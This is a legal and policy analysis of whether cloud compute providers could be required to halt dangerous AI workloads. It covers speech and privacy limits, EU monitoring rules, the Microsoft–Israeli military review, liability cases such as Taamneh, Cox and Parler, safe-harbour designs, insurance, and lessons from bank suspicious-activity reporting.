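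Since the 1990s, courts have treated some computer code as speech. Lu argues that a provider's encryption software performs a function but also expresses a public commitment to privacy, so a law requiring the provider to undermine the software would force it to contradict that commitment. If so, the government would need to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. She thinks a general backdoor would fail this test because it would expose a huge amount of data to find a few dangerous projects, whose owners could evade it by adding their own encryption or splitting up the work.

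This is probably the weaker half of Lu's analysis. The early cases on encryption code involved academics who wanted to share it, and the court in the best-known case later withdrew its opinion. Several scholars argue that code is not speech when it merely makes a machine do something. A 1994 law also requires American phone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks, which is hard to reconcile with a broad right to refuse compelled engineering. But the law does not require them to decrypt messages for which they lack the keys, so it offers little support for a backdoor into a customer's protected workload.

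### Europe's ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, rules out any general obligation on them to monitor the information they store or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. The Act covers hosting services, and its preamble gives cloud computing as an example.

The EU's Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this rule in *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), when it ruled out an order making a social network filter all its users' files for pirated music. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), it allowed a court to order Facebook to remove copies of an unlawful post, as long as Facebook did not have to assess independently whether similar posts were unlawful. By analogy, an EU country could order a provider to stop the workload on a named account if its law gave grounds to do so, but it probably couldn't require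 the provider to search every customer's data for dangerous models. It is less clear whether the ban covers counting chips or metering electricity, since these are the provider's own measurements, not information a customer has stored.

The EU could write an exception into a later law, but the exception would have to be proportionate because the 2012 judgment also relied on fundamental rights, including the protection of personal data and the freedom to conduct a business.

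Under the Digital Services Act, hosts are expected to respond to notices, but a notice gives a host legal knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A warning that a customer's model has dangerous biological skills would rarely meet that standard, because experts would have to test the model and training it might not be illegal. The EU would need a separate law to require hosts to act on such warnings.

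The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits searches when a workload contains personal data such as medical records. A cloud provider usually handles this data on its customer's behalf, and may do so only on the customer's documented instructions unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise. A European statute could therefore authorise a proportionate inspection, but a provider that searched a German hospital's training data only because American law required it would risk a European fine. The GDPR would not restrict searches of data consisting entirely of, say, protein structures, because those are not personal data.

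### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military in 2025 are a test of whether a provider can act on a warning without reading the customer's data. In May, after employees and the public raised concerns, Microsoft (2025) reported that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, but Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

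On August 6, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use. Nine days later, the company announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the article contained "additional and precise allegations".

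On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specified subscriptions of the defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. The review had used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These contained evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account. Smith wrote that Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's content. He also acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

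Microsoft concluded the inquiry in June 2026, as The National reported in *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Covington's findings had not changed, and neither the law firm nor its technical consultants had accessed the content. Microsoft had also given the ministry a chance to show that it was using the disabled services properly.

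A provider can act on notice without opening a customer's files. Microsoft received a specific allegation, checked it against records it already had, heard from the customer and withdrew some services while leaving others running. The milder form of a notice duty would require roughly these steps, although no such duty applied.

The case gives less reason to think that this method would find most dangerous workloads. Microsoft had reviewed similar kinds of evidence a few months earlier and found no breach. The second review started from a much better tip, which came from people who knew things the company didn't. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that the investigation did not establish exactly what the military had stored or how it had used it.

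The alleged misuse was also unusually visible in billing records, because storing millions of phone calls a day takes a lot of disk space. According to leaked documents cited by The Decoder, the Israeli military reportedly had 11,500 terabytes of data on Azure's Dutch servers. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might take up no more space than a harmless one. Microsoft also had internal emails and messages to search, and it sold the ministry professional services as well as computing. A start-up that rents 5,000 chips through a website would leave far fewer records to review.

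Microsoft also acted slowly, announcing the cut-off 50 days after the *Guardian*'s article. By then, the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands, and sources said it planned to transfer the data to AWS, according to the newspaper's report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. A developer could copy a model's weights to another cloud in far less time. A notice duty meant for emergencies would need a temporary measure, such as slowing the job or freezing the account while the provider investigates. This would sometimes hurt customers that had done nothing wrong.

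Better warnings would help with both problems. Microsoft has since given employees an anonymous way to report suspected misuse of its technology. Employees who work with a customer may know what the customer's project is for, so their reports could provide precise warnings without routine searches of customers' data.

### Whether customers would leave

Predictions about lost trust are easier to find than measurements of it. Heim and colleagues warned that oversight of compute providers might affect American companies' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Content Moderation* lists dependence on foreign providers among the concerns that arise when cloud companies police what they host. Both worries are plausible, but a legislator could not use them to estimate how many customers would leave.

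Cloud companies' products are slightly better evidence. AWS offers a European Sovereign Cloud, which restricts remote access by staff and the movement of data out of the customer's chosen region more tightly than its ordinary service does. Amazon presumably expects enough demand to justify the cost. But customers may want such a service because of foreign surveillance, sanctions or their own country's rules, so its existence is weak evidence of how they would react to a halting duty. The operator can also still switch off a customer, so a sovereign cloud addresses the fear of inspection better than the fear of disconnection.

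Israel has acted on these fears in its cloud contracts. The Decoder reports that Amazon and Google committed, under a government programme called Nimbus, to building data centres in Israel specifically to keep government and security data out of foreign regulators' reach. Citing the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, it adds that defence IT units have moved large parts of their cloud infrastructure to the two companies, and that the defence ministry wants a smaller contract with Microsoft when the current one ends.

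That is real behaviour, but by the customer that Microsoft had just cut off, and the work might have moved to Nimbus anyway. It doesn't show whether Microsoft's other customers felt threatened. The military units moved to two other American companies rather than to a purely national cloud, and many of the ministry's agreements with Microsoft continued.

The prediction that customers would turn to encryption has partly come true, even without a legal duty to halt workloads. Lu notes that AWS began automatically encrypting new files in its main storage service in January 2023. Wider use of customer-held keys would seriously hinder a law that relied on reading content, but would have much less effect on one that relied on names, invoices and chip counts.

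Some privacy advocates even want providers to cut off more customers. In May 2026, EFF, an American digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in urging Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses. These groups, however, speak for the public more than for cloud customers.

No confidentiality rule removes customers' fear of being cut off, and any duty to halt could add to it, even if providers never had to read customers' files. However, customers already accept contracts that let providers suspend them on vague grounds. A law that named the grounds and gave customers a hearing might make suspension more predictable, at least if it also limited providers' freedom to suspend customers on other grounds.

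### Which duties require a search

A provider can meet a duty to be able to halt workloads, or obey an order that names an account, without examining what any customer is running. If a court wants to see a customer's data before issuing an order, it can authorise a search limited to that customer.

A strict notice duty would not require a provider to search the customer's content, since a credible notice would be enough to trigger the halt. A milder duty to investigate the notice would put more pressure on the provider to search, because a provider that fears punishment for a careless investigation will want to open the customer's files. Legislators could reduce that pressure by defining an adequate investigation as checking the provider's own records, asking the customer for an explanation or a signed test result, and referring unresolved cases to an authority. Some accurate warnings would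 then remain unproven until the authority obtained a warrant or the customer cooperated.

How much a provider must inspect under a monitoring duty depends on what it has to find. It can look for very large training runs in its billing and usage records, which Lu thinks the government could lawfully require it to report. To find dangerous models, it would have to examine the code, data or outputs of customers whom nobody suspects. Customers who rent raw machines now expect providers not to do this, and the Fourth Amendment and the European monitoring ban are most likely to block this kind of search. The conflict is smaller in managed model services, where the provider already handles requests in readable form and many customers have accepted automated screening.

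## Liability for failing to halt and for halting wrongly

If a provider leaves a workload running after a credible warning and people are hurt, the victims may sue it for failing to act. If it halts the workload and the warning turns out to be false, the customer may sue for lost business. A legal duty to halt increases the first risk, and how providers respond to warnings will depend largely on how that risk compares with the second.

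### Negligence

A plaintiff suing for negligence in an American court has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, acted less carefully than a reasonable person would have, and so caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. Suppose an engineer warns a provider that a customer is training a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The provider ignores the warning, and a few months later someone uses the model to start an outbreak. A victim who sued might easily show that the provider was careless, but would have a much harder time showing duty and causation.

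Courts don't usually require one person to control another. Most exceptions involve a special relationship or a dangerous object. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a particular person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk driver may be liable for the crash.

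A closer comparison may be a landlord whose tenant keeps a vicious dog. In *Uccello v. Laudenslayer* (1975), a California appeals court held that a landlord who actually knows the dog is dangerous and has the right to end the tenancy owes a duty of care to people it might bite, but doesn't have to inspect the property for dogs. A compute provider that has received a specific warning about a workload and has a contractual right to suspend it is in a similar position, though no American court appears to have applied this reasoning to a cloud company and an AI model.

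The victims would also have to show that halting would have prevented the harm. The provider could reply that the customer had copies of the weights and would have finished the job on another cloud. That reply is weaker for a training run so large that few other companies could have hosted it.

Purely financial losses are even harder to recover. The Eleventh Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, held that the online broker Robinhood had no tort duty to avoid causing purely economic loss when it stopped customers from buying certain shares in January 2021. A shop that lost a week's sales because an AI system attacked its payment company might lose its claim for the same reason, but the family of someone who died in an outbreak would not face this obstacle.

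A statute could settle the question of duty. In many states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself, or as evidence of it, if the law was meant to protect people like the victim. So if legislators want only a regulator to enforce a duty to halt, the statute should rule out private lawsuits. Otherwise a provider that expected only a capped fine could also be sued over each death.

### Knowingly helping a wrongdoer

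Victims can also try to hold a provider liable for knowingly helping a customer commit a wrong, but two recent US Supreme Court decisions have made this difficult.

In 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American antiterrorism law, alleging that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. According to the official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in a wrong, so as to help it succeed. The companies knew they played some role in ISIS's activities, but the family had not shown that the companies knowingly and substantially helped the attack.

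The Court treated the companies' relationship with ISIS as passive and largely indifferent, much like their relationship with other users. Because the family complained mainly about a failure to act, it needed a strong showing of both assistance and guilty knowledge. The family also identified no duty to cut off customers who used a service for illegal purposes. The Court added that even breaching such a duty would not have turned the companies' distant inaction into knowing and substantial assistance. A provider that broke a new law requiring it to halt dangerous workloads would therefore not automatically become its customer's accomplice.

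The second decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), concerned an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share pirated songs. Cox warned subscribers and suspended some accounts, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for piracy, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

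The Supreme Court ruled for Cox in March 2026. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended the service to be used to infringe. The copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and continuing to provide the service is not enough.

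In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, legal scholars Cotropia and Gibson (2026) say the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'", but they think the decision is good on balance because it gives lower courts a fairly workable standard.

*Cox* is a copyright ruling, so it most directly protects compute providers from claims over customers who train models on pirated books or music. *Taamneh* is the better guide for most other harms. A provider that keeps serving a customer after a warning is unlikely to be liable as an accomplice under either decision. Aiding and abetting requires that someone has actually committed a wrong, but warnings about AI usually describe a risk, and training a dangerous model is mostly lawful.

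That protection has limits. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept a wider form of liability. In her view, a court can infer intent when someone acts knowing that a wrong is substantially certain to follow. Her example is a person who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot someone. Cox would not have been liable under this test because a notice identified only an internet connection, so Cox couldn't know who in the household, or which neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, had shared the songs.

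A compute provider would often have less of an excuse. If a notice shows that a criminal group is using a named account to attack hospitals, the provider knows who the wrongdoer is and what the group is doing. The provider knows much less when the customer is an AI developer with millions of users of its own. Sotomayor discussed a similar case, in which Cox sold access to smaller internet companies and did not know which of their customers were infringing copyright.

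*Taamneh* may also protect a provider less if it has close ties to its customer. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and resell its models, so a court might see them as less distant and indifferent toward Anthropic than Twitter was toward ISIS. Howe (2023) reports in *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* that Justice Jackson called the decision narrow and said that other facts might lead to other results.

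Courts have also read some criminal statutes more broadly. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* contrasts *Taamneh* with a 2010 decision in which the Court broadly interpreted the crime of providing "material support" to terrorists. A provider that knowingly rents machines to a listed terrorist organisation could commit this crime even if nobody can connect the machines to an attack. As with an order duty, the provider only has to check its customers against an official list.

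### Lawsuits over a wrongful halt

The social network Parler sued AWS in January 2021 for cutting it off, and asked a federal court to order AWS to restore the service. Parler did little to moderate its users' posts, and AWS said it had repeatedly complained about posts that encouraged violence. On January 9, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account the following night, and Parler went offline.

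In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc.* (2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused on January 21 to order AWS to restore Parler's service. One of Parler's three claims alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter, but Parler had no evidence that the two had acted together. Another alleged breach of contract, because one clause gave a customer 30 days to correct a material breach before AWS could terminate the agreement. However, the next clause allowed AWS to terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and it could suspend a customer for any breach. Parler did not deny that posts on its site broke AWS's rules, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

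Parler's remaining claim was interference with its business. Under Washington law, it had to prove that AWS knew about a contract or business expectation, intentionally disrupted it for an improper purpose or by improper means, and caused damage. Exercising a legal right in good faith is not improper, and Parler had offered little more than speculation about AWS's motives.

Being driven out of business can justify an emergency order, but Parler weakened its request by admitting that money could compensate for much of the harm. Rothstein also rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host the posts, as quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*.

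Parler dropped the case in March and sued in state court. By then it was back online with another host, so it asked for money rather than reinstatement, MyNorthwest reported. It argued that having 30 days to fix the problem or find another host was essential, according to Engadget's *Parler sues Amazon again, this time in Washington state* (2021), and it claimed to have lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year in advertising revenue, according to GeekWire. Amazon moved the case to federal court, and Rothstein later sent it back, according to The Chronicle's *Parler's Dispute With Amazon Headed Back to King County Superior Court*. No published ruling appears to have decided whether AWS owed Parler anything, so the 2021 order is only a judge's early view of the claims.

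Even so, the order suggests that a broad suspension clause protects a provider well when the customer's breach is obvious. Anyone could read the posts on Parler, but a dangerous training run is much harder to prove, and the developer would probably deny having broken any rule. The policy AWS relied on in 2021 also prohibited activities that "may be harmful to others", which might cover a dangerous model, but the provider would need evidence of the danger. A provider that competes with its customer would also find it harder to show good faith. If SpaceX halted Anthropic's work at Colossus 1, Anthropic's lawyers would surely ask for internal messages about xAI.

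Even a customer that wins may recover little. In *Terpin v. AT&T Mobility LLC* (2024), a man who had lost cryptocurrency to hackers sued his phone company. The Ninth Circuit held that his contract excluded consequential damages, meaning losses that follow indirectly from a breach, and that he couldn't avoid the contract by suing for negligence. Cloud contracts commonly limit liability in similar ways. The developer's customers usually have no contract with the provider, and their losses would mostly be economic, so they would struggle to sue for negligence too. A patient injured because a hospital's AI service stopped would have a stronger negligence claim.

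An official order to halt a workload removes most of the provider's risk of liability to the customer. Contract law generally excuses a company from doing something that a valid government order forbids, and AWS's standard agreement already allows termination at a government's request. Under a notice duty, the provider would halt on its own judgement, so it could be liable to the customer unless the statute protected it from such claims.

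### The suspicion at which a provider halts

The two kinds of liability together determine how suspicious a provider has to be before it acts. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that a workload is dangerous, W the cost to the provider of a wrongful halt, and F the cost to the provider of wrongly failing to halt. If it halts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)W. If it leaves the workload running, its expected cost is *p*F. Halting is cheaper when

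*p*F > (1 − *p*)W, or *p* > W / (W + F).

| Legal arrangement | W | F | Provider halts when its suspicion exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes are costly | $10 million | $100 million | 9% |
| Failure is much more costly | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% |
| Full immunity for halting | $0 | $100 million | 0%, so almost any suspicion is enough |
| Failure costs as much as a first fine under SB 1047 | $10 million | $50,000 | 99.5% |
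| No penalty for failure | $10 million | $0 | It never halts |

The threshold for halting depends only on the ratio of W to F. Suppose a wrongful halt would cost society $500 million and a wrongful failure to halt would cost it $10 billion. Halting is then worthwhile if the probability that the workload is dangerous exceeds 4.8%. A provider facing costs of $10 million and $200 million would halt at the same point, though it would pay for only 2% of the harm in either case. Legislators could therefore reduce both liabilities by the same proportion and still get sensible decisions. But a provider with less at stake would spend less on checking whether a warning was true.

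A very heavy penalty for failing to halt would push providers to act on unreliable alarms. If only one alarm in 54 is correct, as in the earlier classifier example, and W is $10 million, a provider would halt on every alarm once F exceeded $530 million, and would be wrong 53 times out of 54.

A provider loses the customer's rent even when a halt is correct, and the formula leaves out that cost. If R is the cost of a correct halt, the threshold becomes W / (W + F − R). For example, a provider might lose $70 million in rent from any halt, owe another $10 million in damages if the halt was wrongful, and owe $100 million for wrongly failing to halt. Its threshold would be 80 / (80 + 100 − 70), or about 73%. Full immunity from the customer's lawsuit would lower that only to 70%. Immunity matters most to providers whose main worry is being sued, and a company with billions of dollars in AI contracts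 may not be one of them.

Regulators will also miss some failures to halt. If they catch only half, the provider's expected F falls from $100 million to $50 million, and the threshold in the table's first example rises from 9% to about 17%.

Lowering W directly may work better than raising F. Suppose a provider can slow a job for a day, at a cost of $1 million if the suspicion is wrong. If a day's delay is enough to prevent the harm, the provider should slow the job when it thinks the chance that the job is dangerous is above about 1%. It could then investigate before deciding on a full halt.

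### Designs for a safe harbour

A *safe harbour* protects a business from liability if it meets stated conditions. Four existing laws show how differently legislators can distribute that protection.

| Law | Protection for acting against a customer | Protection for leaving things as they are |
|---|---|---|
| US bank reporting immunity | Covers reports to the government, but not closing an account | Limited protection if law enforcement asks in writing for the account to stay open |
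| US copyright safe harbour | Covers removing material in good faith | Applies until a host learns of specific infringement, and afterwards if it acts quickly |
| Section 230(c)(2) | Covers voluntary, good-faith restrictions on objectionable material | None, though another part of section 230 protects hosts of other people's content |
| EU Digital Services Act | No general immunity from the customer's contract claims | Applies until the host learns of illegal content, and afterwards if it acts quickly |

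American banks have to report suspicious transactions. Federal law protects them from lawsuits by the customers they report, although courts disagree about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. Under a similar rule, a compute provider could give evidence to an authority without fear of a confidentiality claim, and officials would decide whether to halt the workload. Banks are also protected when they keep an account open at the request of investigators, who sometimes want to watch a criminal's account before it is closed. Similar protection could be useful for compute providers, and a provider that agreed to wait would need written proof of the request.

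The copyright safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 has rules to protect both the person who complains and the user accused of infringing. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that hosts must remove infringing material quickly after a proper notice and must have a policy for ending service to repeat infringers. They don't have to monitor their users. If the user objects to a removal, the host generally has to restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the person who complained goes to court. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can be liable for the damage this causes.

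That procedure would work quite well for a notice duty on compute providers, but its timetable would not. Two weeks offline could ruin a start-up, and a developer running a dangerous model shouldn't be able to get its machines back just by objecting. A short halt followed by a quick decision from an authority would suit both cases better.

A safe harbour also has little effect unless there is liability outside it. Sotomayor complained that the *Cox* majority had made the copyright safe harbour obsolete for internet access companies, because they no longer face any realistic risk from serving known pirates. The majority replied that the DMCA created defences and did not impose liability. The law firm Perkins Coie expects most service providers to keep following the DMCA for extra protection (*Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, 2026).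 But a legislator who offered compute providers a safe harbour without first creating a duty would give them little reason to meet its conditions, since they already face little risk from doing nothing.

Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act protects online services that voluntarily restrict material they consider violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It reduces liability for halting wrongly without increasing liability for failing to halt. Whether a training run counts as "material" is unclear, and a provider that halted because a law required it to might not be acting voluntarily. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit refused to extend the protection to a company accused of blocking a rival's software for competitive reasons. A safe harbour for compute providers should have the same limit, because some of them compete with their customers.

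Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a host that investigates in good faith and with care does not lose its exemption from liability merely because it investigated. But if it finds illegal content, it then knows about that content and has to act.

A good liability rule would probably protect compute providers for temporary halts that they report promptly to an authority and support with written reasons. It would also protect a provider that investigated a notice properly and wrongly decided to leave the workload running. But if following procedure guaranteed full protection in both cases, the provider's only stake in avoiding either mistake would be its own commercial interests, such as rent, reputation and its shares in the customer. Courts would therefore need some power to penalise a provider whose stated reasons were a pretext.

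### The reward for not looking

Many of these rules make a company liable only for what it knows. Suppose a provider could spend $1 million investigating a suspicious customer. If it finds nothing, it has wasted the money. If it finds a dangerous workload, it must either halt the workload and lose $70 million in rent or carry on and risk a penalty. If it doesn't investigate, it keeps the rent and can truthfully say it didn't know.

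Online services faced this problem in the 1990s. A federal court held in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it neither reviewed the contents nor had reason to know about them. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York court ruled that Prodigy could be liable as the publisher of a user's post, partly because it screened what users wrote. Congress passed section 230 in 1996 partly to overturn the *Prodigy* ruling.

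Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only in fairly extreme cases. In the patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which Ochoa discusses, the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so recklessness or carelessness was not enough. Under that standard, a court might treat a provider as knowing of a danger if it told staff to delete an engineer's detailed warning unread, but probably not if it had simply never hired anyone to investigate customers. Confidential computing would be especially hard to challenge as deliberate ignorance, since hospitals and banks have good reasons to want a provider that can't see their data.

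Legislators could make providers liable for what they *should* have known. That would remove the incentive to stay ignorant, but cautious providers would then search their customers' workloads, which would bring back most of the problems of a monitoring duty. Ochoa notes that courts applying the copyright safe harbour avoided this by requiring knowledge of specific infringing activity, because otherwise hosts would have had to search for it.

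A narrower solution is to stop providers from pleading ignorance of warnings they received but didn't read. The law could require each large provider to publish an address for urgent notices, staff it at all hours, and record what it did about each notice. If a notice named the account, described the danger and included supporting evidence, the provider would be treated as knowing about it from the moment it arrived. The provider still wouldn't have to search for danger, but it would gain little by leaving a notice unread.

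### Insurance

Insurance could help a provider pay victims, but it also changes the provider's incentives. In the example where W is $10 million and F is $100 million, a policy that paid $90 million of F would leave the provider with $10 million to lose from either mistake. It would then halt at 50% suspicion instead of 9%. An insurer could counteract this by inspecting the provider's procedures or charging more after a careless decision. Covering 90% of customers' claims for wrongful halts as well would also restore the 9% threshold.

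Technology companies can already buy insurance against some claims that their services failed or harmed another business. Policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and some American states don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages. A provider that deliberately suspended an account might also have to argue with its insurer about whether the policy covered that decision.

Cover for catastrophes is much harder to find. A compute provider can probably insure against a lawsuit from a start-up whose workload it wrongly halted, but not against the full cost of a pandemic. Insurers have no record of AI disasters to base premiums on, and one dangerous model could produce claims under thousands of policies at once. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

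Congress dealt with a similar problem for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the current version, operators of large reactors buy the available private insurance, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a second fund. Large compute providers could share a similar fund, which would give them a reason to care about one another's standards. But the nuclear scheme caps what operators owe. A cap low enough to make AI disasters insurable would reduce F, so a provider would need stronger suspicions before it halted a workload.

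## What happened when banks and web hosts were given similar duties

Banks and web hosts have had to police their customers for decades, so their records show how companies respond to such duties. Each of the main rules resembles at least one of the four kinds of duty to halt AI workloads, though none matches exactly.

| Rule | What the company does | Closest kind of duty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
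| US sanctions lists | Refuses to deal with named parties | Order | The government |
| US suspicious-activity reports | Looks for suspicious transactions and reports them | Monitoring, but with a report instead of a halt | The bank, then investigators |
| UK consent procedure | Reports a suspicious transaction and holds it | Monitoring, followed by an official decision | The bank, then officials |
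| US copyright takedown | Removes material after a proper notice to stay protected from liability | Notice, in its strict form | At first, the person complaining |
| EU terrorist-content rules | Removes specified material within an hour | Order | A national authority |
| US law on child abuse images | Reports images it knows about, without having to search | Notice, but with a report instead of a halt | The company, then the police |

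### Bank reports and how investigators use them

American banks must identify their customers, monitor their accounts and report transactions that look criminal. A bank generally has 30 days to file a report, and filing one doesn't oblige it to close the account. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Banks and other businesses also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which are required even when nothing looks wrong.

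Penalties affect how much banks report. Egan and Heim write that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN imposed three penalties totalling more than $1.3 billion.

The reports' usefulness is harder to judge. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency searched FinCEN's database in 94% of their cases in 2025, but only 11.7% of their new investigations began with a report from it. They mostly used the database to learn more about people they already suspected. A similar scheme for compute providers might therefore be more useful for investigating developers whom officials already suspect than for finding unknown ones.

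According to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, systems at 19 large American banks produced about 16 million alerts in 2017, from which the banks filed 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all the reports, about one alert in 625 would have led to an inquiry. The institute represents banks that want lighter rules, and its measure understates use because investigators can read a report without contacting the bank.

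Investigators also use only a small share of the cash reports. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, counted roughly 167 million over ten years. Law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of them, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972. If the Treasury had adjusted it for inflation, it would have been $72,880 in 2023, and there would have been at least 90% fewer reports. A fixed computing threshold could similarly become outdated as chips get cheaper and ordinary companies begin to cross it.

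FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its database, and about 90% said the information was valuable. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the survey shows only that officials like having the data, not what they achieve with it. FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

Checking names is much cheaper than looking for suspicious behaviour. The same 19 banks spent about $2.4 billion and employed over 14,000 people on complying with anti-money-laundering rules, but only $173 million and 915 people on checking names against American sanctions lists. A median of one check in 2.5 million found a true match. A compute provider that only had to obey orders and check names against lists could expect its costs to be closer to those of sanctions checks.

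Investigators can also send banks, through FinCEN, the name of someone they reasonably suspect of laundering money or financing terrorism, and the banks check whether that person is a customer. In fiscal year 2025, investigators asked about 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per name. A similar system could help an authority find a developer that had split a project among several clouds, and providers could answer from their billing records.

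### Closing whole classes of accounts

A bank can close an account that it finds too troublesome to monitor. When banks do this to a class of customers, such as money-transfer shops or charities working in war zones, regulators call it *de-risking*. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that about 80% of banks near the border with Mexico limited or refused accounts for customers they considered a high risk for money laundering, because those customers attracted extra regulatory scrutiny.

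The US Treasury concluded in its 2023 *De-Risking Strategy* that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop customers. Suppose a bank must spend $50,000 a year monitoring a customer that brings in $20,000 of profit before that expense. The bank can save $30,000 a year by closing the account, even if it thinks the customer is almost certainly honest. It would keep an equally risky customer that brought in $1 million.

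Under a monitoring duty, compute providers would probably do the same. A small biology start-up might find no cloud provider willing to accept it, while a leading developer with far more dangerous models could rent as many chips as it wanted. The duty would then reduce the number of customers that providers had to worry about without reducing the main danger.

Banks keep some businesses as customers but file reports about them indefinitely. They report marijuana businesses, even those that are legal under state law, because marijuana remains illegal under US federal law in most circumstances. According to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), in roughly 80% of these reports the bank states only that a marijuana business was involved and flags nothing suspicious. In about 13%, the bank records that it ended the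 relationship.

### The "crying wolf" model

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) shows how a heavy fine for unreported money laundering can make banks' reports worthless. In its model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the money is criminal. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether there is a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. If it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. Reporting an honest customer costs the bank only the paperwork.

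A bank that has monitored a transaction will report it when

fine × chance of being caught × chance that the transaction is criminal > cost of a report.

Suppose that 1% of transactions are criminal. The bank's system flags 90% of these, and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. Monitoring a transaction costs $1 and reporting it costs $50. For simplicity, suppose the government always has a 5% chance of uncovering a crime that the bank didn't report.

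| Fine for a missed crime | What the bank does | Share of transactions reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $14,000 | Doesn't monitor | 0% | No reports |
| $14,000 to $892,000 | Reports what its system flags | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Above $892,000 | Reports everything | 100% | 1% |

Even a transaction that the system has cleared has about a 0.11% chance of being criminal. If the fine is above $892,000, that chance makes a $50 report worthwhile for the bank. But if the bank reports every transaction, its reports give the government no new information about which ones are criminal. In Takáts's full model, in which the government also chooses how hard to investigate, prosecutions then fall to the level they would be at with no reports. Society is worse off than with no fines, because the bank has also wasted money on monitoring and paperwork.

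Takáts suggests lower fines, a guaranteed period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, though a legislator worried about AI catastrophes might instinctively raise them. The government will investigate more harmful crimes harder, so a bank that fails to report one is more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine has the same effect.

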